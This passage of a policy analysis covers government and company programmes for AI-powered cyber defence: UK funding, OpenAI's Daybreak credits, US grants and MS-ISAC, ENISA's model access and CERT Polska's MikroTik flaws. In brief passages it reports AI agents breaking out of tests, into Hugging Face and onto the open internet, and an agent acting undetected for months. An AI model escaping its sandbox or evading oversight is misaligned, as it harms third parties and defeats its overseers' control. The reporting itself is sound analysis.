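These figures are invented. If wrongly switching off uploads costs a council £2,000, and waiting for a person would allow £200,000 of damage, the agent should act once it is about 1 percent sure that an attack is under way. If wrongly shutting down a hospital's test system costs £1 million, and waiting would allow £250,000 of damage, it should be at least 80 percent sure. The hospital knows these costs much better than the NCSC does, but it has to set the rules before an attack, because an agent that must wake a manager at three in the morning would lose most of its speed advantage.

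Owners' authority offers less protection against mistakes in national blocking. If a central system wrongly lists a domain as malicious, every organisation that follows the list could lose access to it at once. The NCSC has not yet publicly explained how an owner could refuse or reverse such a block.

Red agents carry a different risk, because one with permission to probe a water company could stray into its supplier's systems. OpenAI's agents demonstrated this risk when they broke out of a test and into Hugging Face. In a statement about such incidents, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, called for strong safeguards and real-time oversight, because detecting a problem afterwards "will not be enough". Cyber Shield will have to meet the same standard. The Budget also set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to agents that go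 wrong.

#### Findings that nobody acts on

Other critics doubt that organisations could keep up with what the agents find. Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive told ITPro that he wanted to hear how the government would deal with the models' output. Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio told Computer Weekly that old equipment, patching timelines and uneven experience with AI would keep defences from working at "true machine speed". This worry seems well founded, since weaknesses outside the domain name system took a median of 32 days to fix, even with reminders from the monitoring service.

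GC3 has acknowledged that finding a flaw "isn't the same as fixing" it, and that AI-written patches still have to pass through human review without overwhelming the reviewers. The NCSC admits that Cyber Shield "faces significant delivery challenges", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. It plans to address these by starting with a limited group of defenders in government and critical sectors, and moving to commercial products later. That should show where repairs are delayed before the scheme reaches thousands of organisations, as long as the NCSC publishes repair times as well as the number of flaws found.

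### What the government has paid for

| Announced in 2026 | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| January | £210 million | Government Cyber Action Plan, for the public sector |
| April | £90 million over three years | Existing schemes, including help for small and medium-sized businesses |
| October | £60 million | First phase of Cyber Shield |
| October | £70 million | A centre at the NCSC to find vulnerabilities with AI |
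| October | £40 million | National Agentic Security Unit |
| December | £24 million | More AI-powered defence of government systems |

The £90 million goes through schemes that DSIT and the NCSC already ran, according to the Cabinet Office's *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK Government*. It is not Cyber Shield funding, although Jarvis announced it in the same April speech in which he called for AI-powered national defences.

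The £24 million announced in December was probably not new either. The Budget of 28 October had included £154 million to strengthen cyber defences, which is exactly the total of the £60 million for Cyber Shield, the £70 million for the vulnerability centre and the £24 million.

Cyber Shield's £60 million includes a £25 million fund for British companies working on AI and cyber security. It also covers early work on a regulatory "sandbox" for trying out new technology under supervision. The new centre is called the National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, or NERV. Galbraith (2026), in *UK’s £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem*, argues that both projects depend on execution as well as technology.

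#### A voluntary pledge

The government is asking companies to do more to protect themselves through the Cyber Resilience Pledge. Ministers wrote to the leaders of over 180 large businesses in the spring, and the pledge launched in July with more than 60 signatories. Signatories promise to make cyber security a board responsibility and to register for Early Warning, a free NCSC service that alerts organisations to suspicious activity on their networks.

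The third promise concerns Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic security. In April the government wanted signatories to require it across their supply chains. By July they only had to take a "risk-based approach" to requiring it, according to DSIT's *Businesses across Britain sign up to Cyber Resilience Pledge*. This is more practical for a company with thousands of small suppliers, but it gives each signatory a lot of discretion over how much to require.

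SC Media's *UK government launches Cyber Resilience Pledge with M&S and Capita signing up* (2026) notes that the pledge cannot be enforced. Marks & Spencer signed after cyber incidents the year before, but Co-op, Harrods and Jaguar Land Rover were not among the signatories. The promises should still do some good because, according to the NCSC's annual review, most successful attacks on British organisations use known vulnerabilities, weak passwords or deception.

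#### The bill and the missing plan

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would be binding. It would update rules from 2018 on essential services such as electricity, and extend them to data centres and larger companies that manage other organisations' IT. The House of Commons held the bill's second reading, the first main debate, on 6 January, and by October the bill was in the House of Lords. Martin (2026) reports in *UK’s long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* that enforcement is unlikely before 2028.

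On 12 October the government said it would "explore" strengthening the bill against AI systems that escape human control, and look at how organisations should report near misses. Narayan, who announced AISI's renewed access to American models the same day, said he, Jarvis and the cyber minister would lead the urgent use of frontier AI to find weaknesses in government systems.

Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, complained that the announcement brought "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She added that the reporting rules, if introduced, might apply only to victims of an incident, such as hospitals and utilities, and not to the AI companies.

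The government had already said in the announcement it would work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry out the measures. Narayan had also promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The Budget two weeks later partly addressed the complaint by providing money, but it created no duty for AI developers. It also committed the government to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches, which Martin thinks could matter more to the technology industry than the spending.

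One practical reason to take time over reporting rules is that utilities can't report near misses they don't notice. Neal Swaelens, chief executive of Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that mandatory reporting would achieve little unless organisations could see what their agents were doing. He cited an OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal that took months to detect and disclose.

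By 26 November, the government had still not published the National Cyber Action Plan, which is supposed to cover the whole economy. It first planned to publish it by the end of 2025, then in the summer of 2026, and then in mid-November. Martin's sources gave 9 December as the new date but could not explain the latest delay. The week before, a House of Lords committee had warned that the government "appears complacent" about potentially catastrophic risks, including Russian, Chinese and Iranian cyberattacks. A government spokesperson said only that ministers remained committed to publishing the plan.

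## Help for US states, cities and small utilities

A British council can get help with weaknesses in its websites from one free national service, while an American town has to combine similar help from a federal grant programme, a membership organisation, its state government and, since September 2026, OpenAI. Much of this help requires an employee who can use it, and the smallest utilities usually don't have one.

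### A water utility with nobody to read the report

A hypothetical water utility serves 4,000 people and employs a manager, a clerk and three operators. It controls its pumps with a program on an old PC whose operating system no longer gets patches from its maker. The contractor who set it up connects over the internet to fix faults, and the utility pays him for four hours a week.

A scan of the utility's network lists 60 weaknesses. Nobody on the staff can tell whether an outdated remote-access program matters more than a weak encryption setting on the office printer. The contractor probably could, but he is busy with a failing pump sensor.

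A licence for a capable AI model would help a lot with the list of weaknesses. The model could explain each one in plain English, check the firewall's settings and search the login records for unfamiliar users. It would probably rank the remote-access program near the top, because an intruder could use that program to reach the pumps. It could also draft instructions for the contractor and an email to the manufacturer of the controllers, the small industrial computers that operate the pumps.

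But the model can't rewrite the controllers' software, because the manufacturer owns the source code. The utility has no spare controller on which to test an update, and even a routine scan can make some old controllers stop responding. Somebody also has to know how to run the pumps by hand while the PC restarts. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* reports that many critical infrastructure operators need more people who understand how to protect physical systems, and that extra tools and training don't supply them.

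Suppose each weakness takes the contractor four hours to confirm and fix, at $120 an hour (the figures here are invented). The whole list would take him 60 weeks and cost $28,800. If the model correctly picks out the ten weaknesses that matter most, he can fix those in ten weeks for $4,800. The utility would still have to find that money, and nobody there would notice if the model had left a serious flaw off the short list.

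### What OpenAI offered in September

In April, OpenAI promised to extend Trusted Access for Cyber to governments "at every level". Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies* reports that the plan also named school districts, hospitals and water utilities. OpenAI followed this with *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), published on 3 September, which commits $1 billion to subsidised access to the Daybreak models and products, training, technical support and partnerships.

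The money is for defenders around the world, starting with the United States, where OpenAI calls its work Daybreak for America. The company gives priority to water and wastewater systems, electric grid operators, state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. Other organisations with few security resources can ask for help through the Daybreak website. The announcement sets no maximum size for applicants and no formula for dividing the money. Recipients presumably have to pass OpenAI's usual vetting.

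OpenAI wants recipients to use the full amount within six months, by around the start of March 2027. The short period fits its argument that defenders have only a brief lead over attackers. But a utility whose board meets once a month could easily take three months to get approval and set up the accounts.

Some of the help goes through partners. OpenAI started a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), a nonprofit service that state and local bodies use to exchange warnings about attacks. An initial group of public bodies and water systems gets access to the models, guided training and hands-on help. The same day, security companies announced more than 35 products and services that use OpenAI's cyber models. OpenAI describes these as tools for enterprises, so a small utility would benefit mainly if its contractor or supplier used one.

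#### What has arrived so far

The clearest account of completed work comes from a much smaller offer, which OpenAI made after attacks on US water systems. It offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, access to Daybreak and technical help. OpenAI says the states' and utilities' teams used this help to review code and settings, develop patches and confirm the fixes while keeping the water running. It did not say how many utilities took part or how many flaws they fixed.

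OpenAI also reported that 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were already using Daybreak. These include security companies, defence organisations and law enforcement agencies, so the total is a poor measure of use by small utilities. A meeting that week drew utilities from 40 states and the District of Columbia that together serve over half the US population. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) points out that this figure only measures attendance. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of the MS-ISAC pilot group.

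By early December, halfway through the six months, OpenAI did not appear to have published who the recipients were or how much of the $1 billion they had used. The American share is also uncertain. *OpenAI, Ukraine partner on ‘Daybreak’ program to protect power grids* (Johnson, 2026) reports that later in September OpenAI pledged Ukraine over $1 billion in subsidised tools and resources. If that is the same $1 billion, American utilities will get less of it than the launch suggested.

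### Why a billion dollars in credits isn't a billion dollars

The Census Bureau counted roughly 90,000 local governments in the United States in 2022. If OpenAI divided the whole sum equally among them, each would get about $11,000. The real average must be lower, because states, banks, nonprofits, open-source projects, privately owned utilities and other countries will share the money. Individual applicants may still get much more, since most local governments won't apply. Many are special districts that run a single service, such as a cemetery, and have hardly any computers.

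$11,000 is quite generous for model use alone. Model fees for the British hackathons came to only £13,000 for nine organisations. The hypothetical water utility would have more findings than its staff could read long before it used up its credits.

Help Net Security describes the $1 billion as credit against OpenAI's own products, so the utility can't use it to pay the contractor, replace the PC or buy a spare controller. Technical assistance from OpenAI could fill part of the gap, but the company has not said how much of the total it will spend on such help. OpenAI also sets the prices of its products, so providing $1 billion of model use may cost it much less than $1 billion, although a utility that would otherwise have paid full price does save money.

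### The executive order's promises to local bodies

Executive Order 14409, the June order that created the early-access scheme, also promised help to local defenders such as state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Its second section gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance that would make it easier for them to get cybersecurity tools and services, including covered frontier models "where appropriate".

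Helping towns is difficult partly because CISA can't give them orders. A hospital may find the directive with the three-day deadline a useful example to follow, but the directive doesn't give it access to an AI model.

Neither CISA nor the White House appears to have announced a programme that gives local bodies access to covered frontier models. CISA offers free tools and advice, and its spokeswoman, Christine Serrano Glassner, told Cybersecurity Dive that it regularly provides state and local partners with threat intelligence and expertise. State security teams can get restricted models by applying to OpenAI or Anthropic, but they could have done that without the order. The promise of easier access therefore seems mostly unfulfilled, unless CISA has arranged something in private.

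The order gave the White House budget office 30 days to find out whether any federal grant programmes had money available for "applicants developing advanced AI vulnerability detection". That wording covers a university laboratory or a security start-up, but not a utility that wants to pay someone to act on the results of a scan. The order didn't require the budget office to publish its findings or spend anything, and no findings seem to be public.

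Some local bodies may face more pressure to act without getting more help. Mondaq reports that New York's financial regulator recommended that the companies it supervises review whether they need to find and fix flaws faster. The regulator has not proposed a programme to do this work for them. Community banks will probably have to pay their IT suppliers more as a result.

### A grant programme without new money

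The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program is the main federal source of cybersecurity funding for cities, schools and small utilities. Congress created it in the 2021 infrastructure law and gave it $1 billion over four years. Unlike OpenAI's credits, which have the same headline value, the grants can pay for equipment and services from many suppliers.

States must direct at least 80 percent of the money to services for local governments. SC Media's *State and local governments request $300 million for cybersecurity grants* (2026) reports that this encouraged many states to plan for towns, schools and private companies as well as their own agencies. Some recipients criticised the requirement to contribute matching funds. MeriTalk reports that Congress has also heard complaints that the programme's single model is inefficient for large jurisdictions and that small communities with few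 staff struggle to meet its application deadlines. The trouble with deadlines is worrying because communities that have nobody to write an application often have nobody to read a scan report either.

Tennessee shows how a state can get around this. Its chief information officer, Kristin Darby, told a House subcommittee in May that the programme had helped the state secure nearly 90,000 endpoints (computers and other devices) on local government networks. She said many of those governments could not have set up or maintained such protection without help, MeriTalk's *State Tech Officials Urge Congress To Renew Cybersecurity Grants* reports. The figure comes from the state and counts devices protected, not attacks prevented. Still, protecting that many devices through separate projects in every town would have been very hard.

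The programme's legal status is confusing because Congress must both authorise the programme and fund it. Since 2025, Congress has twice renewed the authorisation without providing new money.

| Date | Permission | New money |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Granted for four years | $1 billion |
| End of September 2025 | Lapsed | None |
| November 2025 | Revived in the deal that ended a 43-day government shutdown | None |
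| Early 2026 | Extended to 30 September 2026 | None |
| Since 1 October 2026 | Probably lapsed again | None |

Route Fifty's *Government funding deal reups cyber grant program* (2025) describes the program's revival in November, and The National CIO Review's *Congress Extends Expired Cyber Laws in New Government Spending Deal* covers the extension that followed. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Cyber Grants for States Are Authorized but Unfunded, Officials Say* (2026) reports that officials were already complaining in March that the renewals came with no appropriation.

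In September the House approved a stopgap spending bill that runs to 11 December. Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reports that the bill extends the law protecting companies that share threat information, which matters for Gold Eagle. The article does not mention an extension of the grant programme, which is also missing from the list in an August draft, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). Another part of the package could have extended it, but technology leaders from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still asking Congress to reauthorise it on 2 November, according to StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026).

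Several proposals would fix this. The House has passed the *PILLAR Act*, which would fund the programme through 2033, but the bill has not moved in the Senate, according to *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO’s congressional priorities* (Quinlan, 2026). In June a coalition of state and local associations asked the Senate for $300 million for one year, roughly what the programme used to spend annually. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington policy group, argued for $2 billion over three or four years.

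Even the $300 million would give each local government little if states spread it evenly. Local governments' 80 percent share would be $240 million, or about $2,700 for each of the roughly 90,000 governments. That might buy the water utility a new PC or half of the contractor's ten urgent repairs. The money buys much more when a state purchases one service for hundreds of towns, as Tennessee did.

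### The warning service that began to charge

For more than 20 years, federal money let state and local bodies use MS-ISAC for free. In March 2025, CISA cut $10 million, about half of the centre's budget, and the rest of the federal money ended that September. The National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026) reports that keeping the services running would cost about $1 million a month. The Center for Internet Security, the nonprofit that runs MS-ISAC, agreed to continue them and began charging for membership.

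When the federal funding ended, MS-ISAC had 18,574 members, including every state and territory. About eight months later, Cybersecurity Dive counted 5,618, a fall of 70 percent. The remaining members were 21 states, two territories, roughly 2,700 local bodies with their own memberships and 2,895 others covered by a statewide deal.

Members left for different reasons. Washington State blamed a budget deficit, and its departure ended coverage for nearly 500 local bodies. Kentucky reviewed its own security programmes and decided that membership was not worth the price. Others had already passed their budgets for the year when the fees arrived. John Gilligan, chief executive of the Center for Internet Security, called keeping almost half of the states at such short notice a "huge success". That may be a fair judgement of the nonprofit's efforts, but 13,000 members had left, many of them small.

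The service can be very useful to a body with no security staff because it contacts them directly. On 3 March 2026, days after the conflict with Iran began, MS-ISAC held a call for nearly 3,700 participants. The next day its operator looked for state and local networks that Iran-linked groups might attack, and warned 57 organisations in under an hour, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Advancing Collective Cyber Defense Across the SLTT Community*. A call warning a small utility that its pump controller is visible from the internet and should be disconnected that night is more useful than a list of 60 weaknesses. The account comes from the operator and doesn't include how many of the 57 acted on the warning.

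Former members also lose help with incidents and may find it harder to keep affordable cyber insurance, since insurers consider whether a customer has such support. Departures also hurt the remaining members, because the centre learns about attacks from its members' networks. In the summer, its data came from roughly 400,000 protected devices and nearly 1,100 intrusion sensors. Both numbers had dipped slightly, but Gilligan said the information was as good as before.

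Statewide membership seems the best way to bring small bodies back, because the state pays the fee instead of the town. The National Association of Counties counted 16 states with such deals in early November, only one more than in the summer, even though many states had started a new budget year in July. The Center for Internet Security's *Standing Strong Together* says the deals make more than 25,000 local bodies eligible, but each still has to sign up. If that figure describes roughly the same period as the summer count of 2,895, only about one in nine had done so.

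The nonprofit also subsidises some of the smallest members directly. In the summer, 254 of the 1,592 members with annual budgets below $25 million got free or discounted membership. Gilligan would not say how long the subsidies would last.

Federal rules made it harder to replace the lost money. At first, states could not spend their cybersecurity grants on MS-ISAC services. In July the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which handles the grants, allowed them to buy individual services but not memberships that bundle several into one fee, because it could not judge whether a bundled price was reasonable (SC Media, *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding*, 2026). According to an undated Center for Internet Security press release, *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*, the grants can also pay for membership. A town would be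 wise to get FEMA's answer in writing before relying on this.

Senator Mark Warner has proposed a more direct solution, a bill that would give MS-ISAC $50 million a year to restore free services and require CISA to contact the members that left, according to MeriTalk's *Warner Bill Would Restore Funding for MS-ISAC Cyber Program*. OpenAI's $1 billion would cover 20 years of this funding if it were cash.

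The membership losses also affect OpenAI's pilot, which depends on training and hands-on help. MS-ISAC has cut staff since losing its federal funding, and new members now take a self-guided tour of a website instead of a welcome session with a person. OpenAI may be supplying its own trainers. If it isn't, the pilot could work well for a small first group but be very hard to extend to thousands of members.

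### State programmes and emergency teams

California has the most explicit state programme for AI-enabled defence. On 10 August Governor Gavin Newsom announced the AI Cyber Defense Program, which is supposed to find vulnerabilities, harden networks and respond to incidents across state systems and critical infrastructure. Mondaq gives no budget or staffing figures, so it is impossible to tell whether a small water utility in the Central Valley could expect in-person help from an engineer or only online information.

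Tennessee also uses AI in its defences, though less visibly. Darby told the House subcommittee in May that AI had become "an integral part of our operational readiness", but did not say how much it cost. She hoped renewed grants would pay for training in AI and security tools. Florida was at an earlier stage, and its chief information officer said the state was "looking at" using AI to work faster.

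New York has done more to get small utilities to act, through a scheme that doesn't depend on AI. In March 2026 it became the first state to set detailed minimum security rules for water systems. According to Broadband Breakfast, the requirements vary with the size of the utility, and the state also provides a grant fund and technical help from full-time civil servants. The rules cover managers who would never have applied for a voluntary offer such as OpenAI's, which mostly reaches those who already know they have a problem. The civil servants' help makes it more reasonable to require these managers to comply. It is too early to tell whether the fund and the staff are large enough.

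After a serious attack, a state can also send people. Governors can call up National Guard cyber units, as Minnesota's did in July 2025 when an attack disabled systems in St Paul. Ohio and Michigan keep reserves of vetted civilian volunteers who can help local bodies. These teams can contain an attack and help restore systems when a small town would struggle to hire anyone. But Guard members and volunteers have other jobs to return to, so they are a poor choice for installing patches every month. And if a single flaw hit hundreds of towns at once, as the PHP flaws could have, most would have to wait for a team.

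Volunteers and Guard members could prepare for this by spending a day at the water utility before an attack. They would then know how to run the pumps by hand, where the backups are and which cable to unplug.

### Who should pay for lasting help?

| Kind of help | Reach | Cost to a local body | Dependence on one supplier | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal grants | Nationwide, when Congress provides money | Matching funds and paperwork | Low | Congress and FEMA |
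| MS-ISAC | 5,618 members in summer 2026 | Annual fee, unless the state pays | Moderate | A nonprofit, to its members |
| State-run team | Potentially every body in the state | Little or nothing | Low, if the state can change tools | Governor and legislature |
| OpenAI's credits | Not disclosed | Subsidised for about six months | High | OpenAI |

The main advantage of OpenAI's offer is that it is available now, while Congress has failed for over a year to fund a programme that both parties say they support. A utility that can use the credits this winter should take them.

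OpenAI didn't say in its announcement what recipients will pay when their credits run out. Fees could drive many of them away. MS-ISAC lost more than two thirds of its members within eight months of starting to charge for a service that had been free. Some members may not have valued the service much, and the fees came at a bad time in the budget year. The same could easily be true of a town that starts using Daybreak in January and gets its first full bill in March.

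Relying on one supplier is risky even while access is cheap. Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days in June because of a government letter unrelated to its customers' conduct. A large bank can switch to another model, but a utility whose contractor knows only one product probably can't. The British hackathon organisers found that a good procedure mattered more than the choice of model, so it makes sense to write down a procedure that works with several models.

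A state-run team seems the best place to put both the credits and the public money. Suppose a state hires five engineers at $150,000 each to look after 200 small utilities, and each engineer spends 1,600 hours a year on that work. Each utility gets 40 hours for $3,750, and that is enough time for the ten urgent repairs in the earlier example. The price is lower than the contractor's $4,800, but it excludes travel, managers and equipment. The engineers would also work on the same controllers repeatedly, so by the tenth utility they would know which update breaks the pump display.

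The plan's main weakness is that states differ widely in money and interest. Washington State couldn't afford its MS-ISAC membership in a bad budget year, and a security team would be just as easy to cut. The strongest argument for federal grants is that they can support poorer states and keep a team going through a deficit, but only if Congress funds them for several years at a time. Colin Ahern, New York's director of security and intelligence, complained at the May hearing that states had to manage risks from foreign governments "while our federal partners step back".

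Accountability is weak under every arrangement so far. FEMA no longer requires grant recipients to complete the Nationwide Cybersecurity Review, a self-assessment that let officials compare local bodies, although it may introduce a replacement. OpenAI reports how much it has pledged but not what small utilities have repaired. A state team could publish, without naming utilities, how many it had visited and how many of their urgent weaknesses remained unfixed after 30 days. It could also ask OpenAI for the same figures before signing up 200 utilities for the credits.

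## Access for European agencies, NATO and Ukraine

European governments depend on the same few companies as American towns do, including OpenAI, but they have no representatives in Congress to complain to about the terms. A decision in Washington can also cut them off. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that existing models, including open ones, can already strengthen Europe's defences, though the Commission concedes that the most advanced capabilities come mainly from outside the EU.

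### Months of asking

In June, Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* relayed a Bloomberg report that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was joining Project Glasswing. The US restriction on foreign users came the same month. In September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. ENISA still didn't have access to the newer Mythos 5.1.

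Anthropic's first partners had received Mythos 5 three months earlier. AISI estimated that closed models lead open-weight ones by 4 to 7 months. If that is right, ENISA lost between about two fifths and three quarters of the head start that Mythos 5 could have given it.

ENISA had other models in the meantime. Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités* reports that the EU got access to OpenAI's tool in July, after months of requests. Since then, ENISA and CERT-EU, the response team for EU institutions, have used advanced models to monitor those institutions continuously. OpenAI has also given the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland access to its cyber models.

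One of ENISA's first searches found four flaws in the code of an EU project. The worst was in Vulnerability-Lookup, an open-source program for tracking vulnerabilities. The program didn't check whether someone had already used an account-recovery link, so an attacker with an old link might have been able to reset the password and take over the account. Developers have since fixed all four flaws.

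ENISA received Mythos 5 just after Anthropic disclosed that four of its models, including this one, had reached the open internet during badly configured tests. An agency examining such a model needs somewhere safe to run it. Techzine reports that the Commission and ENISA are working on a European blueprint for access to advanced models, which includes a secure test platform due by the end of 2026.

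### What 95 percent of 88 leaves out

In November ENISA and CERT-EU published a joint report on a larger search of 27 software projects. By OpenAI's account, the reviewers used several frontier models, including OpenAI's through Daybreak, and tools such as a security plug-in for Codex. The software's maintainers then assessed 88 potential issues and confirmed 95 percent of them as genuine, which works out at 84.

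Maintainers are good judges of such reports because they know the code and have every reason to reject time-wasters. But OpenAI combines the results of all the models, so the 95 percent isn't a score for its own. It also covers only the issues that maintainers assessed. If the models produced N potential issues in all, and maintainers confirmed 84 of the 88 they looked at, the genuine share of the whole lies between

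84 / N (if none of the others are real) and (N − 4) / N (if all of them are)

OpenAI doesn't give N, so the totals below are invented.

| Hypothetical total of potential issues | Lowest possible genuine share | Highest possible genuine share |
|---|---|---|
| 88 | 95% | 95% |
| 150 | 56% | 97% |
| 300 | 28% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 99.6% |

The true share would be close to 95 percent if the 88 were a random sample. But the reviewers may have first discarded anything that looked doubtful to spare the maintainers extra work, in which case the 95 percent reflects their screening as well as the models' performance.

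A test by the security company Echo suggests how much reviewers may have to throw out. Echo searched three widely used open-source projects for flaws using Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the models made 446 findings, which Echo reduced to 121 distinct potential issues. The other 325 were not all mistakes, since some repeated real issues, but someone still had to read them.

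The 95 percent figure also leaves out the flaws that the models missed. In Echo's test, only one of the 121 issues appeared in all three models' results, while 20 appeared in two models' results and 100 in only one's. On average, each model found about 48 issues, or 39 percent. Part of the difference may be chance, because the same model can give different results when it searches the same code twice. Even so, the test is a good reason for an agency to use models from more than one company, as ENISA and CERT-EU did, if it has enough people to check the extra findings.

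### Six flaws in MikroTik routers

CERT Polska, Poland's national response team, is the best-documented case of a European agency using these models on another organisation's product. Rzeczpospolita's *Cyfrowy paraliż. Rzeczywistość gmin drastycznie rozjeżdża się z sukcesami Warszawy* reports that NASK, the state research institute CERT Polska belongs to, received GPT-5.5-Cyber free under OpenAI's access scheme for governments. The team looked for flaws in RouterOS, the operating system on routers made by the Latvian company MikroTik. Telecoms companies, schools and governments in many countries use these routers.

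Sławomir Rozbicki, a researcher at CERT Polska, led the search. Help Net Security's *Hackers exploit RouterOS flaws to hijack MikroTik devices without authentication* (2026) names the models as GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models sped up the analysis and helped explore possible flaws, while people directed the work, tested each idea on real systems and worked out how much damage an attacker could do. CERT Polska then reported its findings privately to MikroTik.

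| Flaw | What it let an attacker do | Reported in the September attacks? |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-67276 | Log in with a forged key | No |
| CVE-2026-67277 | Read memory or restart the router through its speed-test service | No |
| CVE-2026-67278 | Forge trusted certificates | No |
| CVE-2026-67279 | Skip the login check | Yes |
| CVE-2026-67281 | Read files, some containing passwords, through the web interface | No |
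| CVE-2026-86060 | Become an administrator by using a crafted username | Yes |

Xakep's *Уязвимости RouterOS позволяют захватывать маршрутизаторы MikroTik через SSH* (2026) lists all six flaws. The two used in the attacks involve SSH, a protocol that lets administrators control a router remotely. If someone asked to renew the encryption keys while still logging in, RouterOS skipped the rest of the login. That gave an attacker a connection but no privileges. The router also passed the username to another program without checking it properly, so a name that began with a hyphen could change how that program read its instructions. Together, the two flaws gave a stranger full control of the router.

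#### The flaw that attackers found first

MikroTik released its patches on 3 September, sooner than CERT Polska had expected, and held back the details to give people time to update. The Polish team compared the old and new versions to see whether the company had fixed the flaws the team had reported.

The new version contained changes unrelated to the team's reports. It rejected usernames that began with a hyphen or a space and looked for a suspicious administrator account called "ops". Meanwhile, router owners had posted logs on public forums showing a failed login by a user named "-2", followed by the creation of an "ops" account in the same session. CERT Polska's *MikroTrick* (2026) describes how the team combined these clues within an hour, identified the username flaw and sent MikroTik a working trial exploit.

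Attackers were exploiting one of the six flaws, and MikroTik had patched it, before CERT Polska identified it. OpenAI says its models helped to identify all six. *AI Helps Uncover MikroTrick Attack Chain in MikroTik RouterOS* (Paganini, 2026) also credits AI with helping to uncover the combined attack. The models may well have helped with the comparison, but the crucial clues came from MikroTik's patch and the owners' logs. The case is stronger evidence of what a skilled team can do with a model than of a model's ability to find flaws before attackers do.

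#### Confirmed, but installed where?

CERT Polska's *Critical vulnerabilities in MikroTik RouterOS are being actively exploited* (2026), published on 5 September, dates the successful attacks to 2 September at the latest, a day before the patches were released. It also reports confirmation that the patches stopped the attacks. For owners who can't update at once, it recommends closing SSH and several other services to outside networks.

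That confirms the fix but doesn't show how many people installed it. On the day of the warning, the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that scans the internet, found at least 122,500 MikroTik devices that outsiders could reach through SSH. It didn't check how many were vulnerable. Most were outside Poland, with the highest numbers in Brazil, the United States and Indonesia, according to Network World's *MikroTik patches flaws currently being exploited to take over routers*.

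Owners usually have to start RouterOS updates themselves, so MikroTik, for the first time, sent a warning to the phones of people who had its app. Many owners probably don't have the app, and professionals can also be slow to update. *EU cyber scores look healthy* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 45 percent of the IT service providers surveyed by ENISA took over three months to patch critical systems.

Updating also doesn't remove an intruder who got in on 2 September. The new version looks for some known traces and marks the router if it finds them, but CERT Polska warned that a router without the mark may still be compromised. A school that installed the update and saw no mark would still have to check its router's settings for unfamiliar accounts and scripts.

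### How a flaw crosses a border

The Polish team reported the flaws directly to MikroTik, a Latvian company, without needing another government's permission. The CVE numbers let everyone else refer to the same flaws. The team's public warning included log entries and internet addresses connected with the attacks, so a response team in Brazil could search for them the same day. CISA later added RouterOS flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities.

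Reports also go the other way. Within a month, an anonymous researcher told CISA about a separate RouterOS flaw that let an attacker take over a router with a single web request. CISA published the advisory, so European users of a European product learned about the flaw from an American agency. Cybernews' *MikroTik's RouterOS has a near maximum severity bug* reports that more than 367,000 hosts had the relevant web interface open to the internet, though it was unclear how many ran a vulnerable version.

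Inside the EU, national computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs) share warnings through the CSIRTs Network. A second network, EU-CyCLONe, brings together the officials who manage large cyber crises.

Since 11 September, the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, has required manufacturers to send a first warning to a national response team and ENISA within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. That team normally passes the warning to its counterparts in the other EU countries where the company sells the product. The requirement took effect eight days after MikroTik released its patches. Other countries' teams should now hear about such attacks from the manufacturer instead of having to infer them from a patch and forum posts.

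The reporting duty doesn't cover a flaw that a model has found and nobody has yet exploited. Reports of such flaws can still go privately to the maker, which keeps most unpatched flaws out of the central reporting platform. The platform will nevertheless hold information that attackers would want. AISLE, a security company, said in September that it had audited the platform's code.

Hans de Vries, ENISA's operations chief, thinks AI should also change what people expect of manufacturers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Raises the Bar on Vulnerability Awareness and Secure-by-Design Software*, he told a conference in May that a company could no longer plead ignorance of flaws in its own products, since it could now search for them itself. That expectation is fair to a company that sells routers, but it would be much less fair to the volunteers behind a free image library, who have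 no product revenue to pay for the search.

### The EU Cybersecurity Reserve

Early warnings are little help to an organisation that has already lost control of its systems. In November the Commission confirmed an attack in which hackers used ARTEX, a publicly available AI tool for finding weaknesses. ASPI cites a Politico report that CERT-EU detected the campaign and that several applications went offline as a precaution. The Commission has its own response team, but a smaller body may need to borrow one.

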